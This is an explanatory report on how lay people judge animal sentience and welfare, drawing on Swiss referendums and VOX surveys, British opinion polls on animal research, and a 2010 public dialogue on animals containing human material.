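# How the public judges animal sentience and welfare in dialogues and referendums

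## How is the public asked to judge the treatment of animals?

Governments regulate how people may treat animals on farms, in slaughterhouses and in laboratories, and some ask ordinary citizens what the limits should be. British public bodies have commissioned surveys and discussion events on animal research. Swiss citizens have voted on animal protection since 1893. In the European Union, a million signatures oblige the European Commission to answer a petition, and in many countries people from outside science sit on the committees that review animal experiments. All these people are lay persons, meaning that they are asked to judge without professional expertise. Their answers depend on what they believe about animals, and also on who asks, what information they receive and whether saying yes would require anyone to give something up.

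### Sentience, welfare and moral status

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure or pain. Philosophers also use the word for any subjective experience, as Browning and Birch (2022) explain in *Animal sentience*, but disputes over animal law usually concern the narrower sense. Scientists broadly agree that mammals, birds and octopuses are conscious, but they still disagree about fish, crabs and insects. Trout injected with acetic acid rub their lips on the walls of the tank and eat less, and morphine greatly reduces these effects. Sceptics reply that fish have no neocortex, the part of the brain most closely tied to conscious experience in humans. Browning and Birch regard the scientific question as open, because nobody yet has a theory of consciousness good enough to show which parts of the brain an animal needs in order to feel. A specialist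 who briefs citizens on fish can therefore present evidence but not a settled answer.

Animal welfare means how well an animal's life goes for it, including its health, its feelings and its freedom to behave naturally. Most welfare scientists treat feelings as central. Mellor (2019), in *Welfare-aligned Sentience*, holds that negative experiences can compromise welfare and positive ones can enhance it. The biologist Marian Dawkins disagrees. She has argued for a conception of welfare in which sentience plays no role, because she thinks scientists too quickly assume that an animal's emotional states are conscious. In everyday debate, a farmer may point to the health of hens and a campaigner to their boredom, and both can claim to be talking about welfare.

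A being has moral status if it counts morally for its own sake, so that others owe it some consideration. Jeremy Bentham made suffering the test of moral status in the eighteenth century, and the philosopher Peter Singer holds that the capacity to suffer or enjoy is both necessary and sufficient for having interests that matter. But empirical work cited by Browning and Birch suggests that many non-philosophers treat the capacity for experience as only one of several reasons to grant a being moral status. If so, proof that an animal feels pain would only partly persuade them that it has moral status.

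### Three questions that debate runs together

Judging the treatment of animals involves three questions. Whether an animal feels is a question of evidence, but how much its feelings count is a moral judgment that no experiment can settle. How much people should give up to protect it depends on both answers, as well as on prices, medical need and who pays.

People can judge which mistake would be worse without having settled whether an animal feels. Browning and Birch report an estimate that farms raise at least 250 billion crabs, lobsters, shrimps and their relatives each year. Some of these animals are boiled alive. If they feel it, leaving them without legal protection allows immense suffering, whereas protecting animals that feel nothing would burden some businesses with needless rules. Birch has proposed that one credible indicator of sentience should be enough to consider precautions,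 though some critics want two, obtained independently. Either standard guides policy and doesn't settle whether the animals are sentient, so a citizen can consistently doubt that lobsters feel pain and still vote to have them stunned.

In November 2018, 54.7 per cent of Swiss voters rejected an initiative to subsidise farmers who leave the horns on their cows. The result was not a verdict on whether cows suffer. *Self-signaling in voting* (Mechtenberg, Perino and colleagues, 2024) reports that supporters and opponents tended to agree that dehorning hurts. The official survey after the vote found that 51 per cent of No voters thought the initiative supported the dignity of farm animals, while 42 per cent objected to the subsidy. The campaign also centred on whether the measure would work. Opponents predicted that farmers would tether horned cows to stop them injuring one another, and that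 the cows would be no better off.

### How research law weighs harm against benefit

Harm-benefit weighing is the standard legal way to decide whether a use of animals in research is acceptable. It compares the harm to the animals with the expected gain. European Union Directive 2010/63/EU requires it in the review of every project on live vertebrates and cephalopods (such as octopus and squid). According to *Solving the riddle by puzzling it out*, reviewers ask whether the expected outcome justifies the animals' "suffering, pain and distress", taking ethical considerations into account.

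Applicants must also follow the three Rs: replacement (using a method without live animals where one exists), reduction (using no more animals than the study needs) and refinement (choosing the procedures and housing that cause the least suffering). Reviewers check all three so that animals are spared any harm that an available alternative would avoid.

The benefits of an animal experiment are harder to judge than the harms they are weighed against. Eggel and Grimm (2018), in *Necessary, but Not Sufficient*, argue that reviewers rank knowledge for its own sake low and useful applications, such as a new cancer treatment, high, although nobody can tell in advance whether a given project will produce one. Opinion surveys tend to hide this difficulty. Many lay people support animal use only if certain conditions hold, such as a medical purpose or the lack of an alternative (conditional acceptance).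 A survey question about experiments "for medical research" lets respondents assume that the condition holds, whereas a review committee has to work out whether it does.

### Five ways of asking

Governments and campaigners have used five main methods, and these differ in almost every respect that could affect an answer.

| Method | Who takes part | Information | Deliberation | Does it bind? | What it shows about reasons |
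|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | A sample meant to resemble the population | The question, perhaps a short text | None | No | How many people choose or name a reason |
| Public dialogue | A small recruited group | Briefings, contact with specialists | Hours or days | No; policymakers get a report | Arguments in people's own words, from few people |
| Popular vote | Eligible citizens who choose to vote | Official booklet, media, campaigns | Informal | Yes, in Switzerland | Nothing, unless a survey follows |
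| Petition | Supporters who sign | Mostly the organisers' text | None needed | No; may oblige a reply | The organisers' reasons |
| Committee seat | A few appointed lay members | The research application | Regular, with scientists | Varies by country | Objections to particular projects, if minutes record them |

A survey is the cheapest way to learn how common a view is, but it includes people who have never thought about the subject and have only a minute or so to consider it. A public dialogue is a commissioned process in which a small group of lay people meet specialists and discuss an issue over hours or days, and their views are reported to policymakers. A British dialogue in 2010 dealt with animals containing human material. Observers can see how participants reason from facts to judgments and which facts they ignore. But a few dozen people are too few to give reliable percentages,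 and the organisers choose the specialists and write the briefings. A citizens' panel has much the same strengths and weaknesses. Its members, usually chosen by lot, hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations.

Petitions reveal the least about the public as a whole. If a European Citizens' Initiative collects at least one million signatures, the European Commission must reply but does not have to legislate. The signatures show that many people care enough to sign, but not what everyone else thinks or whether the signatories would still support the demand if it raised the price of eggs.

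The lay member of a research ethics committee, who is neither a scientist nor an animal care professional, sees the most detail. *Reviewing the Review*, a pilot study of ethical review in Sweden, reports that a European expert group has advised reviewers to reject badly designed projects and not to assume that claims of scientific benefit are always correct. That is a lot to ask of someone without scientific training who serves alongside scientists.

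### How a Swiss popular initiative works

Of the five methods, only the Swiss vote combines mass participation with a binding result. In a popular initiative, a set number of signatures forces a binding vote on a constitutional amendment. Citizens cannot use an initiative to change ordinary federal laws, according to *Popular initiative* on ch.ch, the official online guide, so a proposal about cow horns had to be written as a constitutional amendment.

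In Switzerland, a committee of 7 to 27 voters writes the text of an initiative and registers it with the Federal Chancellery, the government's central office. The committee then has 18 months to collect 100,000 signatures, and local authorities check each name against the electoral register. The Federal Council, the national government, sends parliament a report that recommends acceptance or rejection. Parliament must strike down an initiative that mixes unrelated subjects or breaks mandatory international law. Any other initiative goes to a vote, sometimes years later, unless the committee withdraws it.

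Parliament can also make a counter-proposal. A direct counter-proposal is a rival constitutional article. If the committee does not withdraw its initiative, both texts appear on the ballot with a tie-break question. An indirect counter-proposal is an ordinary law, which can take effect if the initiative fails or the committee withdraws it. Without a direct counter-proposal, a citizen who would accept a milder rule must vote either for the whole initiative or for keeping things as they are.

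Before a vote, every Swiss citizen living in the country receives an official booklet. The Swiss Confederation's *Federal Act of 17 December 1976 on Political Rights* (1976) requires the Federal Council to provide a short, objective explanation that takes account of significant minorities and the initiative committee's arguments. It also bars the Federal Council from giving voting advice that differs from parliament's position. In a 2026 booklet, the Federal Council printed the committee's case for Yes beside its own and parliament's case for No, so it wrote the objective explanation while also taking a side. According to gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse Februar 2022* (2022), 85 per cent of voters in February 2022 reported using the booklet, but this does not prove that it influenced them. In the same survey, 71 per cent of those who voted that day on a ban on animal experiments said their choice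 had been clear from the start.

Under the constitution of the Swiss Confederation (1999), an amendment needs a double majority, meaning that most of those voting and most of the cantons, the country's 26 member states, must approve it. An initiative can therefore fail even if it wins more than half the votes nationwide. The result within a canton decides that canton's vote. Six cantons have half a vote each, which makes 23 cantonal votes in all.

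### How VOX surveys collect reasons

A ballot records only a Yes or a No, so researchers rely on the VOX survey to learn voters' reasons. The research institute gfs.bern carries out the survey for the Federal Chancellery after each national vote. It now questions about 3,000 randomly chosen citizens, according to gfs.bern's *Zusammenfassung der VOX* (2026). Invitations go out by post the day after the vote, and people answer online or on paper. In February 2022 the institute obtained 3,168 usable questionnaires, a response rate of 44 per cent.

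Respondents first report how they voted and give their main reasons in their own words, which the researchers sort into categories. Respondents then read arguments from both sides, three for and three against in February 2022, and mark whether they agree with each. gfs.bern treats a wide gap in agreement between Yes and No voters as a sign that an argument mattered to the decision. gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse Juni 2026* (2026) follows the same two steps.

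Each step makes up for a weakness in the other. The open question does not suggest any answers, but many people leave it blank. After the vote on animal experiments, 27 per cent of both Yes voters and No voters gave no main reason. The set arguments draw more answers, but some presumably come from people who had not considered the argument before reading it.

The larger problem is that people answer after they have voted, when they may give a rationalisation, which is a reason they construct afterwards, often sincerely, to explain a choice that had another cause. In the February 2022 survey, 82 per cent of voters had voted in line with the arguments they endorsed, and gfs.bern took this to mean that the decisions were fairly well founded. The same result would also appear if people picked a side first and then agreed with whatever supported it.

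Mechtenberg and colleagues found some evidence for that second reading. Before the 2018 vote on cow horns, they told randomly selected voters about research suggesting that "good-hearted people tend to be good to animals", without mentioning horns or subsidies. Those who received the message agreed more with the arguments for the initiative and more often reported having voted for it. They found the favourable arguments more convincing but were no more inclined to seek them out. The researchers' explanation is that voting Yes had become a better way to think well of oneself. They concede that the message may simply have drawn attention to animals or hinted at the answer they wanted. The votes were also self-reported.

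In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) stopped 160 people in a Swedish park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements. A hidden paper slip then reversed two of the statements, and the experimenters asked participants to read out their answers and explain them. Sixty-nine per cent missed at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the view they had just rejected. Swiss voters decide after a campaign and probably keep to their reasons more firmly than people stopped in a park. In the experiment, politically active participants noticed the switch more often when the statements concerned current controversies. Even so, a coherent reason for a judgement is weak evidence that the person had that reason before making the judgement.

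Some people even misreport how they voted. *How Accurate Are Surveyed Preferences for Public Policies?* (Funk, 2013) compared VOX survey answers with official results for 184 votes between 1987 and 2007 and found an average gap of 4.7 percentage points, with respondents leaning towards the winning side. Those surveys were done by telephone, and the switch to paper and online forms in 2020 may have reduced the pressure to please an interviewer. gfs.bern also weights its sample to match the official result, which corrects the share of Yes votes but not the reasons people give. A project led by the Center for Democracy Aarau has studied voters' reasons since 2023 by repeatedly questioning the same panel, which should let researchers check a reason given after one vote against what the same person said months earlier.

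## Which animals and which purposes does the British public accept in research?

The British government's latest figures on public opinion about animal research come from Ipsos MORI's *Public attitudes to animal research in 2018*, which surveyed 1,011 people aged 15 and over face to face. Sixty-five per cent said they could accept the use of animals in medical research where there is no alternative, but only 37 per cent could accept it for all types of research where there is no alternative. When shown a list of animals, fewer than half accepted the use of rats, and about one in seven accepted the use of dogs.

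The survey lapsed during the pandemic, and no newer wave has appeared. In January 2024 David Main, chair of the Animals in Science Committee, an official advisory body, wrote to the minister to ask for its return (*Public attitudes to animal research*, 2024). In its November 2025 strategy, *Replacing animals in science*, the UK government promised to restart the survey in 2026 and repeat it every two years. In summer 2026 the campaign group Cruelty Free International reported that the government was still advertising for a company to run it (*Our analysis shows that new PM has opportunity to seize initiative*).

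Independent polls since 2018 add little. A YouGov poll of August 2021 covered only medicines and cosmetics. The Vegan Society's *Are we still a nation of animal lovers?* (2026) reports that 85 per cent of UK adults call themselves animal lovers, but the campaign's list of animal uses, which includes food, clothing, cosmetics and sport, omits medical research. The 2018 results are therefore the best available guide to current opinion, though they may be out of date.

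### The surveys from 1999 to 2018

The polling company MORI (later Ipsos MORI, now Ipsos) ran the first two surveys in 1999. *New Scientist* magazine paid for one, and the Medical Research Council, a public funder of research, paid for the other. The Coalition for Medical Progress, an alliance that argued for animal research, paid for the 2002 and 2005 surveys. A government department did not take over the funding until 2006, according to Ipsos MORI's *Views on the use of animals in scientific research* (2012).

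The *New Scientist* poll showed early on that wording affects support for animal experiments. Without any introduction, 24 per cent of respondents agreed that scientists should be allowed to experiment on animals and 64 per cent disagreed. After a preamble on why scientists believe such experiments speed up medical progress, supporters outnumbered opponents. Faunalytics' *Attitudes Towards Experimentation On Live Animals*, a summary of the poll, puts the swing at 22 percentage points.

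From 2002 onwards, interviewers asked people whether they could "accept animal experimentation so long as it is for medical research purposes". In 2002, 75 per cent agreed (of 1,023 respondents), as did 76 per cent in 2010 (of 997), but only 66 per cent did in 2012 (of 1,026). A ten-point fall between samples of that size is too large to be due to chance. Times Higher Education's *Animal research* (2014) reported that the fall alarmed research organisations enough that they committed to greater openness.

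In 2014 the government began a new survey series. Ipsos MORI had revised the old questions, some of them 15 years old, through cognitive testing, which checks how people understand a question. The main statement now referred to "the use of animals in scientific research" instead of "animal experimentation", and its conditions were a medical purpose and that "there is no alternative". The order of the questions also changed, which can alter answers. For these reasons Ipsos' *Attitudes to animal research in 2014* warns against comparing the two series directly.

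Ipsos MORI ran both versions of the statement at the same time in 2014, on separate but demographically matched samples. Sixty-four per cent of 1,000 people agreed with the old statement and 68 per cent of 969 with the new one. Two samples of about a thousand can differ by roughly four points by chance, so Ipsos MORI concluded that the rewording had made no significant difference. But a chart that joined the old series to the new one would show agreement recovering in a year when responses to the old statement showed no recovery.

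*Public attitudes to animal testing* (2014), a press release from the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills, led with majority acceptance and the figure of 68 per cent. The next day Times Higher Education reported the 64 per cent figure from the same survey under a headline about falling support, although the two-point drop since 2012 was well within sampling error. On the new wording, acceptance has barely changed since 2014, at 65 per cent in both 2016 (among 987 people) and 2018.

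### Acceptance by purpose

| Purpose, as put to respondents in 2018 | Accept (%) |
|---|---|
| Medical research, where there is no alternative | 65 |
| Understanding animal health, where there is no alternative | 62 |
| Understanding the human body, where there is no alternative | 56 |
| All types of research, where there is no alternative | 37 |
| Testing chemicals that could harm people | 33 |
| Testing chemicals that could harm pets, farm animals or wildlife | 32 |
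| Testing chemicals that could harm plants or the environment | 22 |

Testing cosmetics has by far the least support. Ipsos MORI measured this with a different question, giving people a list of purposes and asking which the law should allow. Seven per cent picked cosmetics. The list format produces lower figures for every purpose, with only 47 per cent picking new treatments for specific diseases, but support for cosmetics testing is very low even allowing for that. Cosmetics testing is already illegal, but 38 per cent thought that the law permitted it. They were as willing as everyone else to accept medical research.

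Animal testing of chemicals that could harm people gets about half the support that medical research gets, even though it also protects human health. Acceptance fell from 41 per cent in 2014 to 33 per cent in 2018. One possible reason for the lower support is that the statements about chemicals did not specify that there was no alternative. People may also feel they could do without a new weedkiller.

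The public accepts animal experiments less readily for basic biology than for medicine, but more readily than for chemicals. Basic biology here means research into how bodies work without a treatment in view. In its 1999 survey for the Medical Research Council, *Animals in Medicine and Science*, MORI asked 1,014 people whether animal experiments were always, sometimes or never justified for various purposes. For cancer research, 42 per cent chose "always" and 35 per cent "sometimes". For learning how cells work, 13 per cent chose "always" and 43 per cent "sometimes". MORI took this as a sign that people did not understand how much cancer research depends on cell biology. That may be right, but the answers also fit a considered view that an uncertain benefit justifies less harm. According to Eggel and Grimm, professional reviewers rank research in much the same order. Basic research is nevertheless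 the most common reason for experimenting on animals in Britain, and accounted for 54 per cent of experimental procedures in 2025.

### What "no alternative" does to a headline

In YouGov's August 2021 poll, *A third support its use in medical products*, 35% of respondents supported testing the ingredients of medicines on animals and 44% opposed it. When asked whether such tests are acceptable if there is no non-animal alternative, 47% said yes and 30% said no. A newspaper could therefore truthfully report that more Britons oppose the tests than support them, or that more accept them than reject them, depending on which question it cited.

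The condition may not account for all of those 12 extra people, because someone can find research acceptable without supporting it. Seventy-three per cent opposed testing cosmetic ingredients on animals, and 71 per cent still called it unacceptable when no other test existed. Only 10 per cent found it acceptable. So the lack of an alternative makes a difference when people already think the purpose is worthwhile, but has almost no effect when they think it is trivial.

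The 1986 Act on animal research imposes the same condition, allowing the use of animals only where no alternative is available, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which wrote the government's strategy. But when Ipsos MORI showed people a list of statements in 2018 and asked which were true, only 23 per cent chose the one saying that scientists use animals only when there is no alternative. Since 65 per cent had accepted medical research on that condition, at least 42 per cent of the sample accepted it without choosing that statement. Some of them may not have known whether scientists meet the condition, but the 65 per cent figure still measures support for the rule and is little evidence of trust that scientists follow it.

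### The objection on welfare grounds

Outright opposition grew over the same four years. Interviewers asked people whether, because of the importance they placed on animal welfare, they believed animals "should not be used in any scientific research". Thirty-one per cent agreed in 2014, 35 per cent in 2016 and 38 per cent in 2018. The share who agreed that the government should ban all animal research rose less, from 23 to 27 per cent.

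Read literally, both statements rule out every experiment, yet agreement with them differed by 11 points in 2018. *Public attitudes to animal research in 2016* (Clemence and Leaman, 2016) had reported a nine-point gap and linked it to the phrase "animal welfare". The word "ban" probably matters too, because a person can dislike a practice without wanting the state to outlaw it.

Some people agreed with statements that contradict each other. In 2018, 68 per cent accepted animal research if there was no unnecessary suffering and no alternative, while 38 per cent said that animals should not be used in any research. These figures total 106 per cent, so at least 6 per cent must have agreed with both statements. In 2012, Ipsos MORI classed 85 per cent of the public as "conditional acceptors" and 37 per cent as "objectors", so at least 22 per cent belonged to both groups. To count as an acceptor,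 a person had to agree with only one of four statements, including one that experiments should be limited to life-threatening diseases. People tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out, and a respondent may also use a sweeping statement to express unease rather than to state a policy.

The share of the public who object has risen since 2014 on the survey's own measure, but it had also risen before. On the old questions, it was 39 per cent in 2002, 29 per cent in 2006 and 37 per cent in 2012. Young people were the most concerned about welfare. Among those aged 15 to 24, only 57 per cent accepted animal use for medical research when there was no alternative, but 76 per cent accepted it for scientific research when there was no alternative and no unnecessary suffering. Among people over 65, the figures were 72 and 70 per cent respectively. Many younger respondents apparently cared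 more about preventing unnecessary suffering than about whether the research had a medical purpose.

### Rats, dogs, pigs and fish

Interviewers also showed people a list of animals and asked which, if any, were acceptable for three kinds of research. The figures are percentages. The 2016 column comes from Clemence and Leaman and the rest from Ipsos MORI's 2018 survey.

| Animal | Medical research for people, 2016 | Medical research for people, 2018 | Animal health, 2018 | Environmental research, 2018 |
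|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats | 48 | 47 | 48 | 41 |
| Mice | 47 | 44 | 43 | 37 |
| Pigs | 25 | 21 | 24 | 16 |
| Fish | 23 | 21 | 25 | 22 |
| Small mammals such as rabbits | 21 | 18 | 23 | 16 |
| Birds | 20 | 16 | 22 | 17 |
| Cats | 19 | 14 | 21 | 13 |
| Dogs | 18 | 14 | 21 | 13 |
| Large monkeys such as macaques | 17 | 14 | 18 | 10 |
| Great apes | 16 | 12 | 17 | 9 |

Small differences between the least accepted animals mean little. Acceptance of using dogs in medical research, for example, rose by four points between 2014 and 2016 and had fallen back by 2018. The gap between rats and dogs, 33 points in 2018, is large enough to matter. Evidence of sentience cannot explain it, because few scientists doubt that both animals are conscious.

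Responses about fish also suggest that public acceptance doesn't follow the evidence on which animals can suffer. Fewer than half as many people accepted research on fish as on rats, even though scientists still dispute whether fish feel pain. People accepted research on pigs and fish equally, although pigs' capacity to suffer is much less in doubt.

Affection for pets adequately explains the low figures for cats and dogs, but it does less to explain those for fish and pigs. Rats and mice score far higher than every other animal in the table. Mice are 23 points above pigs and fish, while only nine points separate pigs from great apes. Dislike of rodents as vermin may be one cause. People may also be used to the idea of laboratory mice, or think them scientifically suitable. But familiarity alone doesn't explain the gap, because rabbits are familiar laboratory animals too. Rabbits' eyes were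 among the first things people mentioned when MORI's focus groups discussed cruelty in 1999, yet the group of small mammals that includes rabbits scored only 18 per cent in 2018.

Answers about great apes and monkeys are harder to interpret. People may want to spare these animals because they resemble humans or because they seem to have richer minds, and either reason would produce the same ranking. Respondents were asked to choose animals but not to explain their choices. Experiments on how people attribute minds to animals come closer to separating the two reasons.

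Some respondents seem to have considered whether the animal suited the research. Acceptance of using dogs rose from 14 to 21 per cent for research into animal health, which might benefit dogs. For environmental research, acceptance of using fish drew level with or overtook that of every other animal except rats and mice. Purpose can also outweigh species. In the 1999 *New Scientist* poll, more people would let monkeys suffer to develop a drug for childhood leukaemia (52 per cent) than would let mice suffer to develop a new painkiller (47 per cent). For the leukaemia drug, 65 per cent would let mice suffer, and for the painkiller, 35 per cent would let monkeys suffer.

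### The law and the animals that laboratories use

The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 protects cephalopods and all living vertebrates other than humans. Cats, dogs, horses and primates have extra protection. Anyone who wants to use them must show that no other species would be suitable, and must meet further licence conditions, according to the Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026).

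This list resembles the bottom of the public's ranking, but the law treats pigs like rats and sets dogs apart from both, while the public places pigs much nearer to dogs than to rats and mice. Sentience doesn't explain the legal list either, since it gives no obvious reason to protect a horse more than a pig. When officials weigh the harm of an individual project against its benefit, they may also count societal concern, according to UFAW's *Recent Reports and Comments*, an animal welfare charity's review of the 2016 survey.

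British laboratories carried out 2.54 million procedures in 2025, the fewest since the Act came in. Nearly half were for breeding genetically altered animals. Of the 1.32 million experimental procedures, 56 per cent used mice, 16 per cent fish, 10 per cent birds and 9 per cent rats. Ipsos MORI described similar earlier figures as aligned with public opinion. That is true of mice and of the rarity of experiments on dogs. It is less true of fish and birds, which together account for about a quarter of experiments and which about four in five people did not select as acceptable for medical research.

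The specially protected species accounted for 17,317 experimental procedures, about 1 per cent. Of these, 12,101 were on horses, mostly to produce blood products routinely. Laboratories use the same horses repeatedly, so only 100 horses and other equids were new to research that year. There were 2,889 procedures on dogs, 2,236 on primates and 91 on cats. Procedures on dogs rose by 9 per cent from 2024 and those on primates by 15 per cent, while the national total fell.

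Most of the procedures on dogs and primates were tests that regulators require, mainly to check the safety of medicines and medical devices. Most people accept this purpose but not the use of these animals. The survey in which 14 per cent of people accepted the use of dogs in medical research did not mention that the law allows it only when no other species is suitable. YouGov's result for medicines suggests that more people would accept it if they were told this, but none of these surveys included that question.

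## What did British participants conclude about animals containing human material?

In 2010 most participants in a British public dialogue accepted experiments that put human genes or cells into animals, as long as the aim was to improve human health. Most accepted such experiments on the brain too, largely because they did not believe that a few human cells could alter an animal's mind.

Scientists make these animals in two main ways. They can insert a human gene into an animal embryo, which produces a transgenic animal that carries the gene in every cell and passes it on to its young. Sheep altered this way produce a human protein in their milk, and doctors can give the protein to people who lack it. Scientists can also add human cells to an animal, which makes it a chimera. Mice with human cells in their livers can catch hepatitis B, so researchers can test treatments on them.

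The Academy of Medical Sciences, whose fellows are leading British medical scientists, first studied mixtures of human and animal material while the government was revising the law on embryo research. *Inter-species embryos* reports that this study ended in June 2007 with a commitment to further public discussion. Parliament settled the rules for mainly human embryos in 2008, but hardly anyone outside science had considered animals with a little human material in them. The Academy therefore began a second study in November 2009, chaired by the geneticist Martin Bobrow. *Academy commissions Ipsos MORI to explore public views on research* announced that the Academy had awarded £100,000 to a consortium led by Ipsos MORI to gather the public's views.

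### Two days, six case studies and a survey

Ipsos MORI's *Exploring the Boundaries* (2010) reports the results of a public dialogue and a survey. Forty-three people took part in the main dialogue, 21 in Newcastle and 22 in London, and each group met for two full days in May and June 2010. Another 27 joined one of three special groups, which met for about two hours each: patients and carers, people who cared strongly about animal welfare, and people whose religion shaped their daily lives. Interviewers later telephoned 20 of the 70 participants, some of them chosen because they had been critical. In late July, Ipsos MORI also surveyed 1,046 people aged 15 and over, using questions based on what the groups had said.

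On the first day facilitators asked the main groups what separates humans from animals, and taught them some genetics with a quiz and a film. The groups then discussed six case studies, which covered human and animal cells fused in a dish, the sheep and mice described above, monkeys with the gene for Huntington's disease, mice with the extra chromosome that causes Down's syndrome, and rats and monkeys with human stem cells in their brains. On the second day participants ranked real and imaginary experiments by acceptability, discussed regulation and presented their conclusions. Two scientists attended each day to answer questions.

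### Purpose against process

Very few participants called the research right or wrong in itself. Participants first asked whether scientists had tried everything else, and whether they had chosen this method because it was cheap or because it interested them. They also asked whether companies would profit, who would be able to get the treatment, and who would supervise the work.

If the answers were good enough, participants weighed the purpose of the research against the process. They judged the purpose by how serious the illness was and how definite the benefit would be. Almost everyone thought cancer, Parkinson's disease and stroke were good reasons for the research. Fewer thought the same of Down's syndrome, since participants believed that people with the condition lead fairly happy lives, although the case study was partly about the early Alzheimer's disease that many of them develop.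 Some would allow experiments to treat migraine or colour blindness, while a minority would allow them only for the most serious diseases. Many thought improving a healthy person's memory or stamina was a poor reason, and cosmetics a worse one.

Participants weighed the medical purpose of the research against the animal's suffering, its species, the tissue involved, the risk of disease escaping from the laboratory, and how new the research seemed. A convincing medical purpose nearly always outweighed the other factors. This resembles the harm-benefit weighing that the law requires, but participants decided for themselves how much each factor mattered, and Ipsos MORI noticed that some changed their weightings from one case to the next.

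### The monkeys with Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease is an incurable inherited illness that destroys nerve cells in the brain. The case study described monkeys born with the human gene for it. Several had died young, and one had developed involuntary movements of the hands and face at about ten months. Researchers would use the monkeys to study the disease, and this research "may in the long-term help" the development of new treatments.

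The cautious wording in the Huntington's text weakened support considerably, and some participants decided that the experiment should not go ahead. They did not think such a distant and uncertain benefit justified the process. One Londoner preferred the stroke research, in which stem cells might repair a damaged brain, because it had "more of the end result". The stroke research also required monkeys, so species alone doesn't explain the preference. But the Huntington's text also described monkeys falling ill and dying, and no group saw a version without the cautious wording, so the separate effect of that wording is unknown.

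Ipsos MORI attributed the reaction partly to ignorance of how science works, and people often changed their minds once the scientists explained why exploratory research matters. But the cautious wording was accurate, and some participants wanted a guarantee of a cure before they would agree, which a scientist could give only by promising too much. Others asked for more practical limits, such as a cap on the number of monkeys or attempts, after which the work would have to stop.

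### What one extra sentence did in the survey

The survey tested whether knowing the purpose of the experiments affected people's views. Interviewers told everyone that British scientists had for some years been putting human cells or DNA into living animals. About half the sample, 565 people, also heard one sentence explaining that the scientists did this to learn how the body works and to study human health problems. Of these, 48 per cent found the experiments acceptable and 31 per cent unacceptable. Among the 481 who heard no reason, 40 per cent found them acceptable and 37 per cent unacceptable.

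The main text of the report gives the first pair of figures as 44 and 29 per cent, almost certainly by mistake. The summary and the questionnaire at the back both give 48 and 31, and the answers "very" and "fairly" acceptable add up to 48. Elsewhere in the report, 44 and 29 per cent are the shares of people who trusted and distrusted the regulation of this research, so somebody probably copied the wrong pair.

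Respondents then saw a list of conditions and chose any that would make the experiments more acceptable. Forty per cent chose restricting the experiments to serious health problems, and 40 per cent chose keeping suffering as low as possible. Only 14 per cent chose using simpler animals, or animals "less likely to have conscious feelings", such as mice or fish, and 1 per cent said this condition mattered most. These low figures are weak evidence that people ignore sentience, because anyone who thinks mice feel pain had little reason to choose an option that gave mice as an example. The 11 per cent who put reducing suffering first are a better indication of concern about what animals feel.

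Another 16 per cent said that none of the conditions would help. Most of them opposed the research, and Ipsos MORI estimated from their answers that about 15 per cent of the public rejected it on any terms. The other opponents were presumably open to accepting it under some conditions.

### Two views of the brain

People in the dialogue struggled to say what they thought about the brain and reached no consistent position. Ipsos MORI concluded that they saw it both as part of the body's machinery, made of cells that can go wrong and that doctors may be able to repair, and as the source of consciousness and personality that makes people who they are.

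The case studies dealt with cells and damaged tissue, and most participants treated the brain like any other organ. They were no more worried about human cells in a rat's brain than in a mouse's liver. One participant in Newcastle saw no rational difference between "toenails or liver or brain". A Londoner doubted that anything as small as a mouse's brain could "think therefore I am". In the survey, similar shares of people accepted the use of human brain tissue (45 per cent), liver tissue (46 per cent) and heart tissue (47 per cent). However, the question listed the brain among other body parts, which may have encouraged people to think of it as one more organ.

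Participants thought that human material would not give an animal a human mind. The changes seemed small to them, and they believed that a human mind also depends on upbringing, education and culture, which laboratory monkeys don't get. Their idea of a species also mattered. When facilitators asked how humans differ from animals, people talked about language, morality, self-awareness and complex societies. They hardly mentioned bodies, and nobody brought up DNA or common ancestors. Ipsos MORI summed up their view by saying that a cat differs from a dog by its "catness". On that view, being a mouse has little to do with cells, so adding a few human cells doesn't make a mouse less of a mouse.

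When facilitators asked participants to imagine an animal with greater intelligence, some refused, saying it could never happen. Others jumped from a few cells to animals that think and talk like people, without considering the cases in between. Those cases are the difficult ones for a regulator, for example a monkey that remains a monkey but understands more of what scientists are doing to it. A few participants did consider them, and suggested that a monkey with some human cognition might realise it was trapped in a cage and suffer more as a result. One or two also argued that such an animal might acquire a right to life, in which case scientists could not justify killing it when the experiment ended.

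Other participants set an odd limit. One in Newcastle would accept changes to the parts of the brain that control movement but not to those that hold memories, because "it's a human thing to have a memory". Animals also remember, so this limit wouldn't separate human minds from animal ones.

Participants were less calm about some questions involving primates. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects, facilitators in Newcastle asked what proportion of a monkey's brain would have to be human for the monkey to be human. Answers varied widely, and a group that had mostly agreed until then began to disagree. In London, people argued on the second morning about the idea of a human-monkey chimera, as though they had only just taken in what it meant. Participedia's account draws on the independent evaluation of the dialogue by Laura Grant Associates. Discussing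 chimpanzees had a similar effect. Participants had learned from the quiz how much DNA humans share with chimpanzees, and many found it plausible that human material could alter an animal's mind only when the animal was a chimpanzee.

Participants' acceptance of brain experiments therefore depended on their belief that human cells would not change a rat's mind. It does not show whether they would let scientists change it. When participants did imagine an animal with human thoughts, they tended to object. A policymaker who took the general approval as consent to experiments that improve an animal's cognition would be relying on people who thought there would be no improvement.

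### Sperm, eggs and human hands

Participants felt much more strongly about reproduction. They opposed animals producing human eggs or sperm, or playing any part in human reproduction, and some seemed offended by the examples. They thought of any offspring as a human child with a child's rights, perhaps with traces of an animal in its looks or behaviour. They also treated reproductive cells differently from brain cells, because a single egg or sperm helps to make a whole person, while changing a few brain cells might not matter to the brain as a whole.

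The comparison between the brain and reproductive experiments wasn't quite fair, because the brain experiments were tied to real patients and diseases, whereas the reproductive ones were mostly hypothetical and had no obvious use. The faith group, which valued human life above everything else in the discussion, would accept work on reproductive tissue if it helped to produce a new human life. In the survey, 42 per cent accepted the use of reproductive cells, the lowest figure for any tissue but only three points below the figure for brain tissue.

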